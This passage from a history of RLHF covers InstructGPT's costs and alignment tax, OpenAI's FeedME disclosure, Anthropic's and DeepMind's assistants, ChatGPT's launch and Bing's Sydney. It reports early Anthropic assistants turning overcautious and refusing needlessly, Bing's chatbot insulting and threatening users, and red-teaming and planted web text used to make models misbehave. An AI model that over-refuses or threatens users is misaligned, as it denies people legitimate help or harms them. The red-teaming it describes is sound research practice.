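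Even the 73% figure doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because InstructGPT learned from rankings for 33,000 prompts, while the supervised model learned only from example answers. An early reader suggested in *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* that researchers next try to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the preference data. The reader also thought that matching a model a hundred times larger should interest even people who cared only about capabilities. Ouyang and colleagues mentioned some simpler ways to use the preference data, such as training a model to imitate selected answers from the comparisons. They left this for later work, but OpenAI was already selling models trained in much the same way.

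### Computing costs and the alignment tax

Reinforcement learning took about twelve times as much computing as supervised fine-tuning, but both took far less than pretraining, the original training of the base model. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the computing done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations per second. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, or 0.13% of the pretraining total, and reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6%.

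The researchers used a reward model with only 6 billion parameters, even when training the largest language model, because a 175-billion-parameter reward model was less stable and would have needed far more computing. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the whole project, including data collection and experimental runs, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3. They concluded that for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was better value than training larger ones.

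Another drawback was that the models got worse at other tasks. An alignment tax is anything a developer gives up to make a model better aligned, and the InstructGPT paper uses the term mainly for lower scores on standard academic tests. The scores below are for the largest models, with a few worked examples in each prompt. Higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning with pretraining text mixed in |
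|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage (SQuAD v2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translating French into English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the effect of a change that Ouyang and colleagues made to the third step. While the model was learning to write high-scoring answers, it also went on predicting passages from GPT-3's original training text. The new quantity for training to maximise, averaged over many answers and passages, was

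objective = r − β · ln(p / p₀) + γ · ln q

The first two terms are the reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, as in the standard recipe. In the third term, q is the probability that the model gives to a passage of the original text, and γ sets how much the term counts. The researchers used a γ of 27.8 and eight passages for every answer. This doubled the training time but made little difference to the labelers' preferences.

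Strengthening the drift penalty, a simpler solution, didn't work. In tests on the smallest model, the researchers raised β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, but this didn't restore the lost scores and greatly reduced the reward. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect abilities those prompts don't require.

Mixing in pretraining text didn't prevent all of the performance losses. Translation remained worse than GPT-3's, and results were poorer when the prompt contained no worked examples. Without such examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, compared with 13.1 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 15.2 with pretraining text mixed in. Supervised fine-tuning alone had already lowered the score to 15.8, so skipping reinforcement learning would not have avoided this loss.

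In its announcement of InstructGPT, OpenAI wrote that people are less likely to adopt alignment techniques that make models worse at tasks they care about. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a large loss of performance would encourage developers to use more capable but less aligned models, so they modified RLHF partly to make it easier to adopt.

### What customers received

Readers of the announcement would naturally have assumed that the new default models had been trained with RLHF. OpenAI wrote that it used RLHF to make its models safer and more helpful, described the method's three steps, and used the name InstructGPT for both the models in the paper and those on its service. InfoQ reported in *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* (2022) that OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-3 with RLHF to create its new default. Ouyang and colleagues also wrote that their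 work grounded alignment research in systems that customers were using in production.

OpenAI qualified this in a footnote to the announcement, saying that the models on the service were updated versions trained on the same human feedback data using a "similar but slightly different training method". It said it would describe this method in a forthcoming publication.

OpenAI eventually described its training methods in its model index for researchers, a documentation page that is no longer online. According to the index, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, the main instruction-following models on the service for most of 2022, were trained with FeedME, a method that used supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model-written answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for quality. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 using PPO with a reward model.

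| Model | Available | Base model | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | From January 2021 | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning |
| text-davinci-001 | Default from January 2022 | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning on written and top-rated answers |
| text-davinci-002 | By March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Supervised fine-tuning on written and top-rated answers |
| text-davinci-003 | From late November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Reinforcement learning with PPO |

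OpenAI's customer documentation later drew the same distinction. The June 2023 version, reproduced in *OpenAI models overview GPT 3 vs 4* (2023), described text-davinci-002 as similar in capability to text-davinci-003 but trained with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

Both methods could use the same data because the labelers had given each answer a score as well as a rank. But FeedME uses less of it, since the model imitates only the top-rated answers, and it makes no difference whether a rejected answer was mediocre or terrible. RLHF uses every pair of answers in a ranking and also trains the model to avoid bad ones.

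RLHF may still have influenced the supervised models. Jan Leike, who led the project with Ryan Lowe, said that the top-rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, and that probably very few came from base models. If some of those earlier models had been trained with reinforcement learning, text-davinci-002 was partly imitating their behaviour.

The date of the index is uncertain. One critic of OpenAI dated it to October 2022, but it covered text-davinci-003, which came out only days before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November. The name GPT-3.5 also reportedly first appeared in public in the index, and a journalist still called GPT-3.5 "previously-unannounced" the day after ChatGPT's launch, in the news report *While anticipation builds for GPT-4, OpenAI quietly releases GPT-3.5*. The version now cited therefore probably dates from the end of November, though OpenAI may have published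 an earlier one.

The same critic called the episode a definitive case of lying and challenged others to name anyone who had read the announcement correctly before the index appeared. Another commentator replied that OpenAI had never explicitly said text-davinci-002 was the model in the paper, and that a very careful reader could have avoided the mistake. The commentator conceded that the company had done little to correct the mistake, although individual researchers had corrected it.

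The footnote makes it hard to argue that OpenAI lied outright. But "slightly different" was a misleading description of a method that used no reinforcement learning, and the shared name made confusion almost inevitable. The confusion also affected research. One researcher wrote at length about the strange behaviour of text-davinci-002, such as its tendency to settle on the same few answers, and attributed it to RLHF. He discussed this with dozens of people over several months before learning that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF.

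The disclosure also changes the date of adoption. FeedME counts loosely as preference training, because labelers chose some of the examples by scoring answers rather than comparing them. If it is included, OpenAI had adopted preference training by January 2022, but it did not release a model trained with the full RLHF procedure until text-davinci-003 in late November. That was about 26 months after the summarization paper of September 2020, whereas the January announcement had implied a gap of 16 months.

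For most of 2022, therefore, people impressed by OpenAI's service were responding to supervised fine-tuning on well-chosen answers and, from text-davinci-002 onwards, to a better base model. One developer who worked with the models most days wrote that the big improvement came with text-davinci-002, and that text-davinci-003 was less clearly better. This is one person's impression, and text-davinci-002 also had a new base model. But it fits OpenAI's description of the two models as similar in capability, and Christiano's view in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that imitation worked nearly as well.

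Other developers nevertheless learned the recipe from the paper. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) gives the paper's three-step sequence as the standard one for 2022 and 2023. OpenAI had decided to use that sequence in a product before it could know how the public would receive ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's success cannot have been its reason for adopting RLHF.

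## Anthropic and DeepMind before ChatGPT

By September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, two laboratories besides OpenAI had trained chat assistants with RLHF: Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, and DeepMind, which had helped develop the method. Neither had released its assistant to the public. Both had recruited researchers from OpenAI's early projects, so it is hard to tell whether the published papers alone would have been enough to train these assistants.

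### Where the researchers went

Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI developed the method together. The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues lists six authors, including three at DeepMind, two at OpenAI, and Tom Brown, who gave no employer. The two groups kept working together. Irving and Amodei, then at OpenAI, co-wrote the 2018 Atari paper with Jan Leike and Shane Legg of DeepMind, according to the reference list of *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023).

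Several of these people then changed employers.

| Researcher | Early RLHF papers | Later role |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020 | At Anthropic, led the building and testing of the reinforcement learning infrastructure |
| Tom Brown | 2017 and 2019 | At Anthropic, led engineering, including the design of the reinforcement learning systems |
| Geoffrey Irving | 2018 and 2019 | At DeepMind, was one of three supervisors of its chat assistant, Sparrow |
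| Jan Leike | 2017 and 2018 | Left DeepMind for OpenAI, where he was one of the two leaders of InstructGPT |

Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he took over OpenAI's language team when Irving left for DeepMind, and that Leike took it over when Christiano left in 2021. Leike had come to OpenAI from DeepMind.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) is Anthropic's main account of its RLHF work. Of its 31 authors, eight had also co-written OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, but only Amodei and Brown had worked on the four early RLHF papers. Newcomers did much of the practical work. Yuntao Bai ran most of the RLHF experiments, and Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse built the reinforcement learning system. They had experienced colleagues and a published method to follow, from OpenAI's 2020 summarization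 paper. The team thanked Christiano, Leike and Jeff Wu, a co-author of the 2019 and 2020 papers, for comments on a draft, so the two companies' researchers were still in touch.

### Anthropic's assistant

Anthropic tried simpler methods before turning to human feedback. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, published in December 2021, Askell, Bai and colleagues described human feedback as complex and potentially costly, and wanted to reserve it for goals they could not reach more easily. They began with a prompt of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant behaved well. Then they trained the model to respond as if the prompt were always there, a technique called context distillation. They found that learning from preferences worked much better than imitation when answers ranged from poor to excellent, as summaries do, but hardly better when an answer could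 only pass or fail.

For the RLHF project, Bai and colleagues hired people to chat with the model, which offered two replies at every turn. Some workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful and honest reply. Others did red teaming, which meant trying to make the model misbehave, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and choosing the more harmful reply. The two kinds of conversation went into separate datasets.

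| Model that wrote the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, usually showing the best of 16 replies as scored by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Successive RLHF models | 22,000 | None |

Anthropic supervised the workers who judged its model much less closely than OpenAI had. Bai and colleagues let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected them by reading their conversations instead of checking their choices. About 20 workers supplied some 80% of the early data. Researchers and workers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, compared with 77% in the summarization project. The assistant still improved, which suggests that a new adopter could manage without OpenAI's elaborate training of labelers. But the workers who judged the improvement came from the same pool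 as those who supplied the data, so the result mainly shows that the model had learned to produce responses that this pool preferred.

The last row of the table comes from about five weeks in which the team retrained its models roughly weekly. Each time, it trained a new reward model on all the comparisons so far, trained new assistants against it, and gave those assistants to the workers for more comparisons. A reward model trained on mediocre replies is unreliable at scoring good ones, and the weekly rounds supplied better replies to train on. To check that the benefit did not come just from more data, Bai and colleagues trained one assistant on 44,000 comparisons from the first stage and another on an equal number from all three stages. Workers clearly preferred the second. The weekly schedule was a compromise between the continuous collection that had caused trouble at OpenAI in 2019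 and the large batches of 2020.

### When helpful and harmless conflict

A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at predicting which reply people would find less harmful. A model trained only on harmlessness data did poorly at predicting which reply they would find more helpful. The two goals can conflict. If someone asks how to rob a bank, for example, the most helpful answer is also the most harmful.

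Training on both kinds of data solved much of the problem, but some early assistants became far too cautious, advising users to seek therapy at any sign of displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed the way they had collected the data. A model can score very well on harmful requests by learning to refuse, which is easier than learning to be useful. And because red-teaming workers always picked the worse reply, the model could learn from the data what to avoid, but had few examples of a good response to a dangerous request, such as an explanation of why the request was wrong. The team partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

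When the researchers made harmlessness count ten times as much in training, the reward model's accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. Even so, workers judging helpfulness alone preferred assistants trained only to be helpful. Those assistants were also far easier to lead into harmful behaviour. A company that wanted only to satisfy its users could therefore have used the method without the harmlessness data.

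### DeepMind's Sparrow

DeepMind's work on language began with question answering. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., March 2022) presented GopherCite, a model that supports each answer with an exact quotation from a web page. The quotations let human judges assess a claim without researching it themselves. Menick and colleagues, who included Irving, wrote that their training followed the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers.

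Six months later, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to conversation in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, which introduced Sparrow, a chat assistant with 70 billion parameters. When Sparrow looks something up, it writes a query for Google Search and bases its reply on a short extract from a result. Judges saw the extract beside the reply. They chose the best of several replies and also said whether each one was plausible and whether the evidence supported it.

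Sparrow also had 23 rules, including bans on making threats, giving financial advice and claiming to have feelings. Judges received one rule at a time and tried to make the model break it. DeepMind trained one kind of reward model on the preferences and another to estimate the chance that a conversation had broken a given rule, then combined their scores for reinforcement learning. It used the advantage actor-critic algorithm instead of PPO, but the procedure was still RLHF in the strict sense.

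Specific rules made judging more reliable. Glaese and colleagues had people rate the same conversations for breaches of specific rules and for harm in general. Agreement between raters was 0.53 for the specific rules and 0.37 for the general one, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The general rule was still useful, because people trying to break it found at least 19 examples of harm that none of the specific rules covered.

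DeepMind tested Sparrow and other systems against two versions of the original model, one that always searched and one that never did, and judges picked Sparrow's replies most often. People trying to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. The original model broke rules about three times as often, according to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022). Training on preferences alone had made replies more popular but had also made rule-breaking more common, the same conflict Anthropic had found.

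Sparrow gave a plausible answer with adequate evidence for 78% of factual questions, but reinforcement learning contributed little to this result. Sparrow generates eight candidate replies and shows the one that the reward models score highest. With the same selection method, a model trained only by supervised fine-tuning reached 76%, too close to show a real difference. Answers supported by evidence can also be false. When the researchers checked ordinary conversations themselves, they rated about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true.

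The training didn't make Sparrow any better at resisting attempts to elicit medical or legal advice, stereotypes or insults. DeepMind had collected less data on these topics to protect its judges' well-being. Sparrow could also find web pages to support bad medical advice, and many of the people who chose the preferred replies had never worked with the rules. On questions too vague to have a definite answer, its average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 means no leaning and 1 means always favouring the stereotype.

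### What fitted existing practice and what was new

RLHF suited companies that already trained language models. It changes a network's parameters but not its design, so the finished model runs on the same hardware and software as before. Glaese and colleagues contrasted reinforcement learning with choosing the best of several replies, which takes extra computation every time someone uses the model. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation during training but adds none to each reply.

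DeepMind took the familiar approach of starting from a model fine-tuned on replies its judges had approved. Anthropic started from its context-distilled model and skipped the usual stage of imitating people's example answers, so developers without such answers could also use the method.

Anthropic's results on standard tests were more encouraging than OpenAI's. Bai and colleagues trained models of seven sizes and tested them on general knowledge, common sense and similar abilities. Models below about 10 billion parameters generally got worse after RLHF. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion, improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and did about as well as before when it contained some. The experiment favoured the large models, because nearly all the feedback concerned replies from 52-billion-parameter models and the format of the multiple-choice questions tended to help large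 models and hurt small ones.

Size can't be the whole explanation, because the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model scored lower than GPT-3 on several tests. The two teams trained their models differently and used mostly different tests. On HellaSwag, which both teams used, GPT-3's score had dropped during supervised fine-tuning, a stage that Anthropic left out.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether RLHF would interfere with programming, a skill that developers could sell. They gave the ordinary RLHF training, which contained almost no code, to models already fine-tuned on Python. Again the small models got worse, this time at writing short functions, and the large ones improved. The gain was modest, and putting a few examples in the prompt of a model without RLHF worked slightly better. But RLHF had not damaged the large models' programming ability, which is the result a company with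 an already specialised model would have cared about most.

The new requirements were mostly people and software. Anthropic needed a chat interface for its workers, staff to manage them, and a reward model as large as the assistant itself. Bai and colleagues wrote that they had little experience with reinforcement learning on large language models, and some of their training runs became unstable. They never got a stable run on their 3-billion-parameter code model and left it out of the results. At DeepMind, reinforcement learning required five models in memory at once. To fit them, Glaese and colleagues trained only the last 16 of the network's 80 layers and shared the other 64 among all five models.

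Prompts were easier to obtain than InstructGPT's dependence on customers' requests had suggested. Anthropic generated 369,000 prompts by showing a language model about ten good questions at a time and having it write more. These were about as useful for training as those written by people.

Anthropic also made it easier for others to begin without their own judges. It published its helpfulness comparisons with the paper in April 2022 and promised to release the harmlessness comparisons later. Bai and colleagues, who had used OpenAI's published summary comparisons, argued that alignment data should be a public good. They worried that safety would suffer if companies kept such data secret, either for commercial advantage or by citing their users' privacy. Anthropic's data came from paid workers instead of customers, so releasing it raised fewer privacy concerns. Open-source developers later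 used it heavily.

### Research, adoption and independence

DeepMind never released Sparrow, so it was not a case of adoption. The company described it as a research model and a proof of concept. In VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, Irving said it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". Asked about commercial uses, he said, "We're not close to there." A failure rate of 8% under attack was a good experimental result but would have been a serious problem in a product with millions of users, some of whom would attack it. Glaese and colleagues also had aims beyond improving a chatbot, and chose conversation partly to gain experience for later systems in which AI models would help people judge other AI models.

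Anthropic was routinely training its assistants with RLHF in 2022. *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human judgments of harm with an AI's but still used RLHF for helpfulness. Anthropic did not release its first public model, Claude, until March 2023, so if only released models count, it adopted RLHF after ChatGPT. ChatGPT may have influenced when Anthropic released a product, but it can't explain the company's choice of RLHF, which came earlier.

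Anthropic's choice of RLHF is also weak evidence of how attractive the method was to outsiders. A commenter on Christiano's essay refused to count Anthropic as a second company with its own RLHF system, because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Amodei had co-written all four early papers and already believed in the method. He and Brown were continuing their own research by using RLHF at Anthropic, and they were much less uncertain than outsiders would have been about whether it would work. The method also suited the new company, since Askell and colleagues named aligning general-purpose AI with human values as one of its main goals.

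DeepMind built two RLHF systems, GopherCite and Sparrow, before ChatGPT, contrary to the same commenter's claim that no other laboratory focused on AI capabilities had done so. But DeepMind was hardly an independent case, because it had worked on the method since 2017 and had hired one of the people who first applied it to language.

Glaese and colleagues compared Sparrow with three conversational systems from developers outside this circle, Google's LaMDA and Meta's SeeKeR and BlenderBot 3, and none of the three used reinforcement learning. Google is the most notable example, because it owned DeepMind and had ample computing power. The LaMDA team also had access to the published papers and was already paying people to rate its model's replies. The team may have lacked people with RLHF experience, or it may have thought that supervised fine-tuning and choosing among several replies were good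 enough.

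## ChatGPT and what other developers learned from it

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 as a free web page where anyone with an account could type a message and get a reply. By one estimate, it had 100 million monthly users two months later. It was hard to tell how much of this popularity was due to RLHF, and Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who had argued about the method for years, came to nearly opposite conclusions.

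### The launch and the reaction at Google

OpenAI (2022) wrote in its launch post that it had trained ChatGPT with RLHF "using the same methods as InstructGPT", apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. Trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model on these conversations and the InstructGPT examples, which it had rewritten as dialogue. To build the reward model, OpenAI had trainers chat with the bot, picked one of the bot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had the trainers rank them. It then trained the fine-tuned model against this reward model with PPO and repeated the process several times.

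OpenAI said RLHF had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful outputs. It also said the method made ChatGPT wordier, because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

OpenAI's employees expected little from the launch. According to a report that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes on his blog, many of them didn't notice it had happened, and the highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week. ChatGPT reached 1 million in about five days (Fortune, 2023). The investment bank UBS estimated that it had 57 million users by the end of December, according to ITIF (2023), an American technology policy institute. UBS also estimated 100 million for January. Hu (2023), in the Reuters story *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, adds that about 13 million people visited each day that month, more than twice as many as in December.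 TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram two and a half years. The UBS figures are outside estimates based partly on web traffic, but growth would have been unusually fast even if the true January number were half as large.

Google's management issued a "code red" after ChatGPT's launch, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, upended the work of numerous groups to respond, according to a memo and a recording obtained by the New York Times reporters Grant and Metz. Google reassigned people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to develop AI products before a conference expected in May. It also asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help, Tabahriti reported in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*. The technology site The Decoder relayed a Bloomberg report that every Google service with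 more than a billion users was to include generative AI within months.

ChatGPT caused some alarm even at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had given Microsoft only a few weeks' notice of the release, and that some Microsoft employees feared ChatGPT would upstage the chatbot they were building for the company's search engine, Bing.

Google's managers were responding to a product that people might use instead of its search engine, and they ordered products in response. None of these reported reactions concerned a training method. Three years later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared his own code red over Google's Gemini, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025).

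### What outsiders could see

Before ChatGPT, few people outside the field could have seen what RLHF did. Anthropic and DeepMind had kept their assistants private, and OpenAI sold its instruction-following models mainly to developers. ChatGPT let anyone talk to a model trained with RLHF, but visitors to the site saw several changes at once. The table compares ChatGPT with the two models that OpenAI's paying customers had been using.

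| | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | By March 2022 | Late November 2022 | 30 November 2022 |
| Base model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Extra training on conversations | No | No | Yes |
| Intended users | Developers | Developers | The public |
| Price at launch | Paid | Paid | Free |

Outsiders could observe the factors in the last two rows directly and read about the others, but nobody could observe which factors had made ChatGPT popular. To find out, OpenAI would have had to launch the same free chatbot several times, each time with a different model and to a public that had never seen such a chatbot before.

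The people who built ChatGPT were unsure why it became so popular. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an article in MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2023) called RLHF the model's "secret sauce", but his four interviewees from OpenAI were less certain. Jan Leike said of the sudden popularity, "we don't understand. We don't know." John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said the new model scored much the same as its predecessors on standard benchmarks but was more accessible and usable. Liam Fedus singled out the conversations added to the training data, which he said had "a big positive impact".

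Leike also said the model was a version of a system that OpenAI's customers had been able to use for almost a year, which suggests that packaging mattered more than training. But he also said that OpenAI had made it more aligned with what people wanted to do with it, and that people were noticing. This suggests that training mattered more, though his description covers the dialogue format and the chat page as well as RLHF.

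### Habryka and Christiano on the cause

Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023, while ChatGPT was still spreading. Some people concerned about AI safety had accused early RLHF researchers of speeding up AI development by making AI more profitable. Christiano replied, in part, that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now".

Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where researchers often discuss AI risk, replied that he found this very confusing so soon after ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 and accounted for most of ChatGPT's success. He later put its share at at least half. He wrote that he had been arguing for about two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models, and he took ChatGPT as a sign that he was right.

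Christiano thought three other things mattered much more. OpenAI had trained the model to talk directly with its users, whereas earlier models were meant for developers. It had also made the model far easier for ordinary people to try. And the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 had been, so a large gap between perception and reality closed all at once. He thought the gap would have closed anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, and that the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had used only supervised training on good dialogues.

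Habryka's first claim is wrong if taken literally. ChatGPT had a better base model than GPT-3, had learned from written example conversations, and came with a different interface and price. But he also made a stronger argument. He wrote that earlier chatbots had failed largely because their makers couldn't stop them from saying controversial things. Comparisons let a developer steer a model's behaviour in many small ways, and writing enough good examples to do the same would take far more work. Without RLHF, then, it might not have been possible to release a chatbot to millions of strangers, even if they came for the interface.

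Christiano answered that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker than GPT-3.5. He thought OpenAI had surely written supervised examples too, and that such examples gave finer control over behaviour than Habryka had suggested. He conceded that supervised fine-tuning gave worse results.

Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing on how much ChatGPT had mattered. Habryka guessed that it had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, which Christiano at first called totally unreasonable. But Habryka was counting everything that large technology companies, start-ups and others spent on AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano said he would probably accept an increase of 2% to 5% in that total. They still disagreed about which part of ChatGPT had caused the increase.

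### The evidence from OpenAI's own models

The closest thing to a controlled test of RLHF's effect is the comparison between text-davinci-002, a supervised model, and text-davinci-003, the first model OpenAI sold with full RLHF. Christiano had seen the two compared head-to-head and described the effects as "real but modest".

One participant in the discussion had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 and found its dialogue unimpressive. He tried ChatGPT on the day it came out and quickly felt that it was far better. Another found ChatGPT roughly on a par with text-davinci-003, though more annoying. If both were right, much of the improvement in conversation came between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, when OpenAI introduced reinforcement learning. But the first participant admitted that he might have prompted the older model badly, and others pointed out that OpenAI could have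 changed the pretraining data or other parts of the training at the same time.

The reception of text-davinci-003, which came out within days of ChatGPT and had a GPT-3.5 base and full RLHF, is more informative. Developers took an interest in it, but it caused no public sensation and no emergency at Google. So Christiano was clearly right that RLHF on a strong model was not sufficient for ChatGPT's success, but it could still have been necessary.

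In a 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Schulman whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought that an outsider with access to GPT-3.5 could have made something "decently close", but not by fine-tuning once on examples that people had written. They would have needed several rounds in which the model wrote answers, people edited them and the model was trained on the edited versions. He said this could have come pretty close to ChatGPT but "would have been non-trivial". He also said that an earlier model trained with reinforcement learning, presumably text-davinci-003, would have been decently close with a chat interface. It was good at writing and poetry but less accurate about facts and its own limits.

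The training takes several rounds because people and models have learned different things. OpenAI had explained in its launch post that the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, while a person writing an example draws on their own knowledge. Suppose a trainer knows when a small museum opened and puts the year in an example answer. If the model never learned the year, training on that answer teaches it to state a year confidently whether or not it has learned one, rather than to be accurate. Editing or ranking the model's own answers reduces the problem because the training then starts from things the model can already produce.

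Schulman's account supports most of what Christiano claimed, because it describes a route to something like ChatGPT without reinforcement learning. It also supports Habryka's complaint that the alternative would have been much more trouble than it sounded. Schulman said the process would have looked "a bit more like RL", with people repeatedly correcting the model's own output. He was guessing, since OpenAI never ran the experiment, but few people were better placed to predict the result.

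Relying on averages also drew an objection, since two models that answer ordinary questions similarly may behave very differently when thousands of people are trying to embarrass them. One commenter suggested that RLHF made good answers only modestly better but did more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by how well it avoids bad answers. Another replied that it depended on the use. He often had ChatGPT answer a question five times and kept the best answer, so the worst didn't matter to him. A search company with a reputation to protect can't rely on its users to do that.

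### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot as part of Bing. Users soon learned its internal name, Sydney, and found that in long conversations it could insult them, threaten them and repeat itself. This looked like the comparison that the argument about RLHF had lacked, because a large company had used a model at least as strong as ChatGPT's and got a much worse result.

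The writer Gwern Branwen proposed an explanation that many people found persuasive, including Willison, who repeated it in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* but described it as speculation. Branwen suggested that Microsoft had received an advanced model from OpenAI without any RLHF, hurriedly fine-tuned it on sample dialogues, and released it to get ahead of Google. Habryka wrote that if Branwen was right, Bing showed what the next-best method after RLHF could do, and the result was "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to repair the chatbot with RLHF.

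This account of Bing's training remains a conjecture, because no first-hand source has confirmed it. Several pieces of evidence favour it:

- Sydney fell into repetitive loops, as base models often do.
- Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI for the model, described fine-tuning, automatic testing and classifiers at some length without mentioning reinforcement learning.
- The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing a chatbot based on an unreleased version of GPT-4 that had not had more training.
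- On 1 March 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on Bing at Microsoft, said that a new control for choosing the chatbot's style switched between "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", which could mean that RLHF was a recent addition.

Each of these can be read another way. The warning, as the newspaper described it, did not specify what kind of training was missing. Parakhin's remark doesn't rule out RLHF in the first version. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Heaven that Bing's model incorporated "advancements from ChatGPT and GPT-3.5", which might have included RLHF. Charles Duhigg later wrote in the New Yorker that Microsoft had used RLHF on its version of GPT-4, with hundreds of workers choosing between pairs of answers. He may have been describing work done after the February release, since the order of events in that part of the article is unclear.

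It is also uncertain whether Microsoft rushed the new Bing. Jordi Ribas, a Microsoft vice-president, said that OpenAI had shared the new model in the summer of 2022, according to ZDNet's *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search*. That gave Microsoft about half a year with the model, rather than just the ten weeks between ChatGPT and the new Bing, although it may have decided late to release a public chatbot. Users in India had already complained in November 2022 that Sydney was rude, in almost the same way as users did after the wider release.

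Outside experts suggested several possible causes for Bing's behavior. In Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus discussed some proposed by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Microsoft might have found a safety filter too annoying in a search engine, switched it off to learn what would go wrong, or relied on written instructions to the model to do the same job. Marcus added that Microsoft might have applied an existing RLHF system to a newer model and found that it didn't work. If so, Bing's behavior would be a failure of RLHF and would count against Habryka's view.

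Even if Branwen was right about the training, the comparison with ChatGPT would be a poor test. Bing had a different base model and searched the web while it talked. Users planted text online for it to find, and once the press had covered its odd behaviour, a search for its own name could bring those stories into the conversation. One participant in the discussion, who accepted that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, pointed out that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA were not repetitive in this way, though neither had RLHF. Good supervised training could evidently avoid at least that fault. Habryka thought it plausible that bad data explained all of Bing's failures, but he doubted it. He offered to bet that supervised training alone would leave Bing with far worse failures than ChatGPT's.

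At most, then, Bing is evidence that careless supervised training makes a bad chatbot. It doesn't show how the kind of careful effort Schulman described would have compared with RLHF. Microsoft's first fix didn't test Habryka's prediction either, because the company only limited the length of conversations.

### Whether others would have adopted RLHF anyway

Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about what would have happened without OpenAI's early work. Habryka noted that, leaving aside Anthropic as an offshoot of OpenAI, no other laboratory focused on making AI more powerful had built its own RLHF system by the time of ChatGPT. He thought a year and a half had passed since GPT-3, long enough for others to have built one if they were going to. Nearly two and a half years had actually passed, which strengthens his argument. The obvious exception was DeepMind's Sparrow, but DeepMind had already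 worked with the method. The Decoder's news article on the launch, *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, mentioned Sparrow.

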